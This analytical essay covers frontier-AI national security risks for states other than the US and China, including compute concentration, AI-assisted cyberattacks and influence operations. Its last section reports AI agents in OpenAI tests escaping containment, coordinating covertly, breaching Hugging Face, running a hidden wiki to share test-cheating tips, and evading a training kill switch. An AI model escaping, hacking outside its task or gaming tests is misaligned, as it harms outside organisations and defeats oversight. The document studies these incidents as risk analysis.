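# National security risks from advanced AI for states other than the United States and China

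## Which states are at risk, and what counts as a national security risk

Advanced AI means general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. The few most capable models at any given time are called frontier models, and companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) calls these two countries producer states and all others dependent states, though the degree of dependence varies.

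States that depend on foreign AI are otherwise as different as Japan, Papua New Guinea and Iran. They all rely on models that foreign companies design and foreign governments regulate, and they may all face attackers who use the same models. The resulting risks include old ones that AI makes worse, such as cyberattack, and ones that come from the dependence itself, such as losing a foreign AI service overnight.

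### How frontier models reach their users

Building a frontier model requires specialised chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to the *Topic Overview* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the American company Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. Operators connect the chips in data centres. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips, the standard size for frontier work in 2026, costs three to five billion dollars and draws roughly 130 to 180 megawatts. The processing power these clusters provide is called compute.

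Developers use compute for training and inference. In training, computers feed a model enormous amounts of text and other data and adjust its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, until its output improves. The trained model is stored as a very large file. Inference means running the model to get answers or work from it, which uses compute every time somebody asks a question. A country that cannot afford to train a frontier model may still be able to run one if it can get the file.

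A state's access to an AI model depends on how the developer releases it. With a closed model, the developer keeps the parameters and sells access over the internet, so a user in Lisbon or Nairobi has to send requests abroad. The developer or its government can cut off this access, which is known as access withdrawal. In June 2026, an American government order led the developer Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the parameters, and anyone with enough compute can run a copy. The Chinese company Moonshot AI did this with Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model it announced in July 2026. Nobody can recall a copy that a government has already downloaded, but the copy does not improve by itself and needs a lot of hardware, and the developer can keep its next model closed.

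### How much two countries hold

The usual estimate is that the United States and China together have 90% of the computing power needed to develop and deploy frontier AI. The figure appears in *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of national AI projects by CNAS, a Washington think tank, and Woodward and Rogoyski repeat it. It comes from a count by Epoch AI, which found about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI clusters in the United States and 15% in China as of May 2025. That count is now a year and a half old, and its data covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used the same source, treat the Chinese numbers as lower bounds.

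A newer estimate is somewhat lower. Using customs records, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, for a combined 82%. The earlier figure of 90% came from counting known clusters, while the newer one follows shipments, so the difference does not show that the rest of the world is catching up. Within the newer series, the American share is rising. It reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the study. China's share also depends on the unit used. According to the same report, China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10% of the computing power, because so many of its chips are weaker models.

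Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its location. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, but this excludes smuggled chips, which by Epoch AI's median estimate would make up about a third of China's total.

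These figures cover all AI chips. "Frontier compute" is a loose name for that, because Epoch AI also finds that a lot of the world's AI compute is not used by the top developers. In a chart by the writer Dror Poleg, built on Epoch AI's model database, the United States and China account for nearly all the compute used to train the leading models. Woodward and Rogoyski, relying on the April 2026 edition of the CNAS index, assign all fifty of the top-ranked models to the two countries; the August edition puts the share at "virtually all". So dependent states hold between a tenth and a fifth of the world's AI compute and almost none of its best models. Their shortage of models is more severe than their shortage of chips, and buying chips does not by itself fix it.

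### How control of a hub becomes power over others

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, gives the standard account of why such concentration matters. Most traffic in global networks runs through a few hubs, because each newcomer wants to connect where everyone else already is. A government with legal authority over a hub can cut other countries off from it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, or monitor what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect.

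Their main examples were financial messaging and the internet. Banks worldwide send payment instructions through SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative. The network has been used for both surveillance and exclusion. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European sanctions that Washington had pressed for.

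Woodward and Rogoyski argue that frontier AI fits the template, except that the hub is a handful of products and the cloud infrastructure that serves them. The June 2026 order closed a chokepoint. The panopticon effect could arise when a ministry drafts its negotiating position with a closed foreign model, because the draft goes to servers under another state's law. This second effect is so far more an inference from how AI services work than a documented practice.

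The analogy with SWIFT has limits. A bank joins SWIFT because other banks use it, whereas a ministry gains little from its neighbours using the same chatbot, so a ministry can change supplier far more easily than a bank can leave SWIFT. A state that runs an open-weight model on domestic machines avoids both effects, at least until the hardware needs replacing. Using a chokepoint also drives customers away. Woodward and Rogoyski give the example of satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny GPS in a crisis, and that possibility alone led Europe to build Galileo, China to build BeiDou and Russia to revive GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. But those systems took years, and the power to cut off an AI service is probably greatest over weeks and months, before the customer has had time to arrange an alternative.

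### Where the other states stand

A state's exposure depends on its place in this supply system, which is hard to determine because the elements its firms supply can differ from those on its territory. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements and record which ones domestic firms supply and which are produced or operated domestically in 47 countries and territories. Swiss-based companies supply nine elements, but only one of them is produced or operated in Switzerland. Vietnam has four elements on its territory and one linked to its own firms. Liu and Turobov stress that neither supply by domestic firms nor location on national territory establishes government control.

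With that caution, the dependent states fall into five rough groups.

Some of these states hold a chokepoint, meaning a point in the supply network that one state or firm controls and others cannot quickly replace. Taiwan is the clearest case, because of the chipmaker TSMC. Although TSMC's factories do not give Taiwan a frontier model, they give the United States and China a stake in what happens to the island, which both protects and endangers it.

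Others host foreign data centres. Gulf states offer energy and capital to attract AI developers (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest, with a planned five-gigawatt campus that a local company, G42, is building and will operate with American partners. In return, it accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China. Hosts also risk attacks on their own territory because of rivalries between other states. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may target such sites to harm a rival, and *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) cites Iran's targeting of data centres with drones.

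Capable users have the engineers, regulators and money to use foreign AI across the economy, and some also have a developer of their own. In France, for example, Mistral trains and releases general-purpose models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) classifies these models as below the frontier because their estimated training compute is under the 10²⁶-operation threshold in a Californian law. It places Canada, home of the developer Cohere, in the same position. Countries like these have the most to lose if their access to foreign AI is interrupted, because they use it the most.

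Other states have little capacity of any kind. Papua New Guinea appears in the CNAS index for the first time in 2026, one of ten new entrants from lower- and middle-income economies. CNAS (2026) now counts 67 countries, plus the European Union, with projects in "sovereign AI". The term means national control over AI, but it is vague unless one specifies which layer is controlled (chips, data centres, models, data or law). Forty percent of the countries in the index each back only one project. The poorest states face less danger from someone withdrawing a service they barely use than from attackers using AI against old, badly maintained systems whose owners cannot run AI defences.

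The last group is the West's adversaries, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Analysts usually list them as threats, which they are, but they also depend on other states for AI. Iran cannot count on legal access to American chips or models, so it is left with smuggled hardware, accounts under false names, and open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese. Beijing could restrict future releases, which leaves Iran exposed to China's decisions instead of those of the United States.

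The groups overlap. The Emirates host American data centres and have also released their own family of open-weight models, Falcon. The common label "middle power" also includes states from more than one group. It refers to a dependent state with enough wealth, industry or diplomatic weight to influence the terms of its dependence, which describes Taiwan, the Emirates and France in different ways. Schwab and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any state without a frontier developer that has some leverage over how companies deploy AI there, through its market, regional influence or rules. Their definition also covers Kenya and Nigeria.

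### Threat, vulnerability and risk

A threat is an actor or event that could do harm, intentionally or not, such as a hostile intelligence service, a foreign export order or a fire in a data centre. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets the harm happen. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. For example, if two countries face the same threat and each has a one-in-ten chance this year of losing access to the same foreign AI model, the country that would have no replacement for a month is at greater risk than the one with a domestic system that would take over within an hour.

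Most risks from advanced AI are not matters of national security, but governments have reasons to claim they are, since the label brings money and emergency powers. A sensible test has two parts. The harm must impair the state's ability to protect its people and essential services, or to make its own decisions free of foreign coercion. Ordinary means, such as markets, insurance and routine administration, must also be unable to repair the harm in time. Both acute risks, which are sudden events that call for an emergency response, and chronic risks, which are pressures that erode security or the economy over years, can meet this test. Costa Rica met it in 2022, when a ransomware campaign that took the form of ordinary criminal extortion led the government to declare a national emergency.

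Woodward and Rogoyski argue that losing access to frontier AI models is a national security risk because the models are becoming operationally significant, producer states can revoke access to them, and adversaries can get similar capability regardless. The last reason matters most, because if no adversary had similar capability, losing access would mainly hurt productivity.

A chatbot outage that stopped office work across a country for a day would involve a real threat and a real vulnerability, but it would be a matter for business continuity plans rather than national security. Firms would miss deadlines, and some would lose money they could not recover. But staff would catch up on much of the work later in the week, companies could sue or switch supplier, and no function of the state would fail. The outage would become a national security matter if the offices included ambulance dispatch,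 or if a foreign government threatened to continue the outages until parliament changed a law. In the second case, the coercion would make it a security matter even if the lost output were just as small.

Now suppose the same outage hits a national cyber defence team during an attack. The team has been using a closed model to read network logs and write patches, while the attackers are running an open-weight model that no one can switch off. This case meets both parts of the test, because the damage grows by the hour and the team needs far longer to find, approve and install a replacement.

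The severity of the disruption still depends on preparation. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the exposure as prospective rather than immediate, because basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions. They add that much defensive work, including sorting logs and deciding which patches to apply first, does not need a frontier model. A team that already runs an open-weight model on its own machines would slow down rather than stop, so the disruption would be much closer to what the offices would face.

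## Cyber, biological and influence attacks that AI makes cheaper

A cyber defence team that loses its AI tools during an attack is in serious trouble only if the attackers have good tools of their own. The argument that AI makes dependent states less secure extends that case to whole countries. It has four steps:

1. AI lowers the cost of attack.
2. Attackers can get capable models wherever they are.
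3. Defenders in dependent states get equal tools later, or not at all.
4. So dependent states grow less secure.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that a defender must have frontier AI to stop an attacker who has it. If ordinary precautions stop most AI-assisted attacks, a state can lag in AI and still be reasonably safe. The evidence on these questions is best for cyberattacks and much more limited for biological weapons and propaganda.

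### What a cyberattack costs

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into without human help. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates a company doing sensitive research and, unlike AISI's earlier ranges, has no deliberate weak route. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), the two OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed each time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

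Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several ways the test was easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally limit the models' help with hacking. No security team was watching the network, which was smaller than most companies' and had no real users. A configuration mistake also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended, roughly what an attacker has after an initial break-in. So the result is good evidence about the models' ability to move through a network, weaker evidence about their ability to get into one, and no evidence about their ability to evade a security team.

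In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published results for a simulated attack on a company, which Woodward and Rogoyski summarise. The best public model of early 2026 completed more than half of the attack, nearly six times as many steps as its counterpart eighteen months earlier. A full attempt cost about £65, and no public model finished. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an AISI range with a small, weakly defended network. By November two models could complete Zero Energy, and the cheaper of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, typically did so for about twice the cost of a failed attempt in the March results.

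AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert about twenty hours. *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (Muvija M and Abdulla, 2026) reports that the British finance ministry, the Bank of England and the country's financial regulator concluded in May that current models exceed what a skilled practitioner could achieve, and at lower cost. AI mainly saves attackers the cost of skilled labour. It does much less to reduce their other costs, such as those of laundering a ransom or using stolen documents.

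### What attackers have done so far

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed the first publicly reported espionage campaign in which an AI system did most of the work. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the company detected the campaign that September and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had deceived Anthropic's coding agent about the purpose of the job. The agent did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work against about thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. The agent also exaggerated and invented findings, so people had to check them by hand.

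These figures come from the company whose product the attackers used. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that AI developers benefit commercially from announcing how dangerous their models are, because doing so also advertises how capable the models are. That is a reason to give more weight to government tests and incidents that victims confirm.

In late November 2026 the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combine freely available hacking software with cheap open-weight models or with illegally resold access to closed ones. The European Commission was among the victims. It detected the first signs of an attack on 22 October, and the attack reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation for more than ten days (Martin 2026, *European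 Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). Investigators found no evidence of a breach affecting staff broadly and knew of no ransom demand. It was the first time the European Union had reported an attack that used an AI tool (Deccan Chronicle 2026, *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms*). On what the Commission has disclosed, the attack falls short of a national security harm, because ordinary administration can repair problems such as late reimbursements. It could not so easily repair the harm from ten days of disruption in a hospital network.

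It is less clear whether AI has raised the total number of harmful attacks. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026) reports that in early November, British officials had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws. The NCSC's later statement covered only AI-assisted attacks, some of which may replace attacks that the same people would otherwise have carried out by hand. Reports from British organisations are also a poor guide to attacks in countries such as Peru or Kenya.

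### How soon attackers everywhere get capable models

The developer of a closed model can monitor for misuse, refuse requests and ban users. Anthropic discovered the 2025 campaign through such monitoring. Nobody has these controls over an open-weight model running on an attacker's own machines, and users can often remove its built-in safeguards. Attackers' access to strong models therefore depends a great deal on how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

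The most recent comparison of open-weight and closed models is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from December. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI published in November, did about as well on three new cyber ranges as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic released in June. Neither completed the hardest range. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The December result suggests that this lag has held roughly steady while both kinds of model have become much more capable.

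The test of the previous Kimi model only five months earlier shows how fast the change has been. In July the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3. On The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5, according to CAISI (2026). It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven in ten for the strongest closed models. In a second test, each model had to turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. Kimi K3 gained full control in none of them, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

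Both sets of numbers need careful interpretation. The testers disabled the American models' safeguards, so the comparison is with those models at full strength rather than with what a customer can use. The Last Ones also has no active defenders and was deliberately given a route in. Still, a separate test found a similar pattern. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that every publicly evaluated model scored zero on a suite of long attack scenarios at the end of 2025. Closed models began solving some of them in early 2026, and Kimi K3 was doing so by the summer. Irregular found that the best closed models were still clearly better at keeping a long operation going when something went wrong.

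OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If the lag of four to seven months persists, an open-weight model will match it between March and June 2027, though this is only an extrapolation. In July AISI cautioned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that closed models had made in the spring, but by December one open-weight model had done so.

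Price will not hold attackers back for long either. At developers' list prices in July, a full run on an AISI cyber range cost about $85 with either of two Anthropic models, from November 2025 and February 2026. It cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model AISI had tested by then. Some attackers can already use closed models through false accounts or illegal resellers, though the safeguards remain on and the developer monitors use.

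### Whether defenders get them later

Access to the strongest cyber models has been very uneven. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access to 12 partners, mostly American technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 other organisations it did not name. American agencies and AISI also had access, and the European Union was offered it after talks. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes the rest of the world as excluded, which left most governments and central banks unable to judge the threat or use the model to defend against it. States that rely on closed models under foreign control can also lose access after it is granted.

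States excluded from a model can still benefit from what it produces. When a large software company uses AI to find and fix a flaw in its product, a ministry in Nairobi that uses the product gets the fix too. In the speech that Martin reports, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that major technology providers now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux project patched more than a thousand in one month. The ministry gets no such help with software written only for its own use, or with old machines that their maker no longer supports. It also has to install the updates, and attackers can use each published fix to find the flaw on machines that haven't been updated.

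Defenders in dependent states can download an open-weight model on the same day as attackers. The third step of the argument is therefore strong if it means that Kenyan defenders get tools later than American defenders, but weaker if it means that they get them later than the people attacking Kenya. A delay relative to attackers matters more for security, but a delay relative to American defenders also matters, because criminals who find American banks harder to rob may turn to easier targets abroad.

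### Why weak defenders may lose while strong ones gain

In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), Rebecca Slayton argued that the balance depends on what it costs particular organisations to build and manage the necessary skills. She disputed the common assumption that attackers have the advantage because they need only one way in, while defenders have to guard them all. In her main case, the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear facilities, she concluded that the attack very probably cost the attackers much more than it cost the defenders. On this view, AI helps whichever side can use it more cheaply, which varies between organisations.

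*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) argues that "trailing-edge" organisations, which run old systems on small budgets, are likely to fare worst. AI strengthens their attackers, but they lack the staff and modern equipment to use AI in their own defence.

Such organisations are exposed because AI can make attacking them profitable. Suppose a criminal group thinks an attack on a town's water company has a one-in-twenty chance of earning $20,000, so that an attempt is worth $1,000 on average. If the attack takes an expert twenty hours at $100 an hour, the group would lose money. If a model does the same work for $85, the group would profit on average. The water company had been protected mainly because attacking it was unprofitable, and AI removes that protection without anyone inventing a new kind of attack. The payoff and the odds here are invented, but the twenty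 hours and the $85 are AISI's figures for its simulated network. A state-backed group need not make a profit, but AI lets it attack more targets, such as every ministry in a country at once.

AI lowers defenders' costs too, though probably more slowly. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports the reasons that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, gave in September. Automated systems learn well from the clear signal of whether an attack worked, and defence has no equivalent signal. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, whereas a bad patch or firewall rule can take down the system it was meant to protect, so a person has to approve each defensive step.

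In its annual review, published six weeks later, the NCSC is more optimistic about the long run. It argues that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders" if they invest, because they own the network and can change it. Britain has allocated £70 million to a centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses across the country's infrastructure, and £60 million to the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents. A pilot project on government systems found hundreds of potential security problems. Britain relies on foreign models, so that reliance alone does not put a country at a disadvantage against attackers. Many poorer states, however, could not fund or staff such a programme.

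The figures on AI's value to defenders are weaker evidence than they look. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an annual IBM study in which organisations that used security AI extensively saved over two million dollars per breach on average. But organisations that buy such tools are probably better run in other ways too, which would explain some of the saving.

### How far ordinary precautions go

The best reply to this argument is that basic security still works. According to Martin, none of the attacks the NCSC had seen up to November 2026 used a new weakness, and good practice could have prevented nearly all of them. AI-driven attacks are also noisy and so fairly easy to detect, at least until someone builds tools for stealth. The New Zealand government's NCSC also advises, in *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence*, that effective security controls remain the best line of defence.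 If installing updates and adding a second login check cut the attackers' chance of success against the water company to one in five hundred, an attempt would be worth only $40, and the group would go elsewhere even at the lower cost of an AI-driven attack.

Zero Energy is the first serious evidence that AI can create access where security is sound. In August, Woodward and Rogoyski could still write that it did not yet do so. AISI built Zero Energy to follow many standard defensive practices, and the models found routes through it that nobody had planted. But Zero Energy had no security team and the models got an accidental head start, so the same might not happen in a well-run company. The NCSC responded to the result in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), declaring that such progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". A week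 earlier it had stressed how preventable the attacks were. The two positions are compatible because the earlier one describes what criminals were doing in the autumn and the later one describes what they may be able to do next year.

"Do the basics" is sound advice, but it also helps least where the danger is greatest, because those governments lack the staff to follow it. British infrastructure, which has far more help than most, faced 200 attacks linked to hostile states in the first five months of 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*, and Horne expects attackers to use AI against outdated technology on a large scale by 2028. A country whose tax office runs on unsupported software is probably already less secure than it was a year ago. A country with well-maintained systems has until roughly the middle of 2027 to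 learn whether the Zero Energy result holds on real networks, since by then attackers may have an open-weight model of that strength.

A cyberattack can harm a country it did not target. According to Chatham House, the malicious program that disrupted hospitals across England in 2017 hit over 200,000 computers around the world and reached the hospitals by accident.

### Biological weapons

It is unclear whether AI makes biological attacks any easier. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory, where one group could use AI models from mid-2025 and the other had only the internet. About 5% of those with AI completed a core set of tasks, compared with 7% of those without, which was not a significant difference.

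This trial is the most direct evidence available because it measured what people did in the lab rather than what a model could write. It suggests that the main obstacle was hands-on skill, which novices do not get from a chatbot. But so few people in either group succeeded that a trial of this size could detect only a large effect. It also did not test trained biologists, who already have the manual skill and might gain more from advice.

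Developers' own assessments of newer models give more cause for concern. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an expert panel with the backing of some thirty governments, several companies added safeguards to models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats that model as reaching the company's lower risk threshold, which covers existing chemical or biological weapons. In November, Anthropic judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel ones. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), agreed with that judgement but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

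These findings conflict less than they seem to. Hong and colleagues measured novices using models that are now well over a year old, while Anthropic was deciding how much caution its latest models called for. Placing a model above a threshold is a precaution and does not show that anyone could build a weapon with it. Neither kind of evidence gives the probability of an attack, so for now that remains a matter of judgement. The measured lag of open-weight models does not inform that judgement, because AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other fields. If an open-weight model did give real help with such weapons, its developer could not withdraw it.

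Access to frontier models matters less for defence against biological attacks than against cyberattacks, because a state protects its people mostly through disease surveillance, laboratories, hospitals and a supply of vaccines. States that lack these were badly exposed to epidemics before AI, and they would be the worst hit if AI made a deliberate one more likely. A state may also suffer from an attack on another, because infectious diseases cross borders.

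### Influence operations

Recent evidence that AI makes covert propaganda cheaper is mixed, even though language models produce fluent text in almost any language for next to nothing. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian campaign, both of which combined ChatGPT with older methods. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (The Record, October 2026) summarises the company's account.

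The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under the journalists' names. The operators also used AI to write social media comments, which appeared to attract little attention.

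The comments were the cheapest to produce and did worst. The material that spread further relied on things a model cannot supply on its own, such as an office with real employees or an editor willing to print an article. AI has made writing nearly free, but the operators still needed time and people to find an audience. If this pattern holds generally, AI will help organised states with money and patience more than it helps amateurs.

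Two campaigns are a small sample, however, and the measures of success are crude. A hundred articles may have had very few readers. An official denial shows that a claim reached a ministry, but not that the public believed it, and the denial may have spread the claim further. OpenAI can also report only on campaigns that use its own service and that it catches. It cannot detect operators who run an open-weight model on their own machines, so the most careful campaigns are probably missing from the record.

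Countries targeted by AI-assisted attacks can depend on foreign companies to detect them. A Latin American government can investigate a suspicious research centre in its own country, but it cannot see who is using ChatGPT to write the centre's documents. It may find out only if an American company looks for the accounts and decides to tell someone.

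## Accidents and loss of control in AI systems built abroad

AI systems can also harm other countries unintentionally. In the summer of 2026, models that American companies were testing broke into the computers of outside organisations, one of which had to fight off the intrusion without knowing its source. No foreign government had approved the tests or could have stopped them.

### What loss of control means

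Governments and developers have no agreed definition of loss of control. RAND Europe, which studied such emergencies for the British government in 2025, recommended that they write one. Here the term means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they fail to stop it in time. A House of Lords Library briefing describes two ways this could happen. In passive loss of control, people stop supervising a system properly because it works too fast to follow or because they trust it too much. In active loss of control, the system works against supervision, which may be because somebody designed it to or because it is misaligned, meaning that its behaviour conflicts with what people intended.

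Loss of control differs from misuse, such as an AI-assisted intrusion, because nobody intends the harm. Ordinary software failures are also unintended, but they don't work around an engineer's fix. A bad update can crash computers around the world, but it doesn't find a new way to crash them after it has been fixed. AI agents, which are models that work through long tasks on their own, can find ways around a fix. In July 2026, OpenAI's engineers rebuilt a server that agents had been using to reach the internet, and the agents found another way through it the same day.

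A government can inspect a bank or power station on its own territory and order the owner to shut it down, but it has no such power over an AI system that a foreign company runs on servers in another country. It cannot examine the model or pause a test, even though its people bear the damage if the model escapes. Withdrawing access to an AI service hurts only the countries that use it, but a model that escapes from a test can also harm countries that avoid foreign AI, because it can reach any computer connected to the internet.

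### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains how OpenAI's models came to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skill on 898 tasks, with their safeguards reduced to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and agents that got stuck on these found ways to exchange messages, reached the internet and searched other companies' systems for the answers. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

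METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated the agents' behaviour and found that about 1,200 agents had used the unauthorised message board and about 700 had taken part in the attack (Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*).

The agents obtained Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, and over the following days they ran code on dozens of its servers and copied some private data. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion and went to the local police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face could identify the attacker only as an autonomous AI system. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, and OpenAI linked it to the intrusion the next day, ten days after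 the agents had obtained the credentials.

The damage was limited, and the agents gained nothing from it. Most already had the correct answers and kept going because they wrongly believed the grading required more.

Hugging Face is headquartered in New York, so this was not a case of harm to a dependent state, but a smaller incident in Germany was. OpenAI's agents spent roughly two months using a largely dormant German wiki to share tips on cheating in tests, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026). Independent researchers found that the agents at times created about 400 pages a day while an administrator deleted about 100 (Hesse, 2026, *OpenAI reagiert auf „Wiki Incident“ und kündigt neue KI-Regeln an*). OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it in September.

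Other developers have had accidents too. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, after a setup error gave the models live internet access. They used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, according to a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Meta reported a case of its own in August.

### Bad containment or a misaligned model

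Woodward and Rogoyski reject the claim, made in much of the press, that OpenAI's models had "gone rogue", because it shifts responsibility away from the people who switched off the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. In their view, the models followed their instructions to find complex paths through a computer system, and nobody had reliably enforced any boundaries.

OpenAI's own findings support much of this. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand the significance of this. The company also had monitoring software that would have raised the alarm more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, but was not running it during this test. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT, the models' tendency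 to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold.

But Woodward and Rogoyski go too far when they say that the models only followed instructions. OpenAI's records of the agents' reasoning show that one agent recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside its task, paused, and then carried on because another agent had told it to. Other agents saw what was happening and refused to join in. A perfectly sealed test would have prevented the attack without changing how the first agent behaved. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* argues that even if the testing environment was botched, that is no reason to play down a misaligned AI. Zvi Mowshowitz's *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace* blames both poor supervision and misalignment, which fits the evidence best.

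Woodward and Rogoyski note that any organisation can practise containment on its own infrastructure without owning a frontier model. This helps a ministry in a dependent state with the AI agents it runs itself, but against agents in a Californian laboratory it has only its ordinary defences. Those defences would probably have stopped Anthropic's models, which relied on weak passwords, but OpenAI's models also used previously unknown flaws.

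### OpenAI's autumn pause

OpenAI tightened its controls over the summer, but they failed again in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got past a restriction that should have limited it to a stored copy of the web and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). A headline in TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* adds that the "kill switch failed". OpenAI stopped that run, then suspended all training and evaluation of its most capable models and their use with software tools. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the wider halt came hours after OpenAI disclosed unexpected behaviour by its agents on American government websites.

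The company lifted the pause on 1 October. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and uses its strongest models to attack the barriers around them to find weaknesses, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. These attacks have found new ways out. A separate system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the company also requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

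OpenAI is also developing safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* compares them to practice in aviation and nuclear power but says that the same rigour is hard to reach with AI. The September incident illustrates the difficulty, because OpenAI's safety case for that run was based on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch it if it did.

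These are concrete improvements, though nearly all the evidence for them comes from OpenAI. The pause was also voluntary, and foreign governments had no say in when it began or ended. In the same week, the American and Chinese presidents agreed to share information on AI dangers. That agreement is only between the two producer states, and Donald Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

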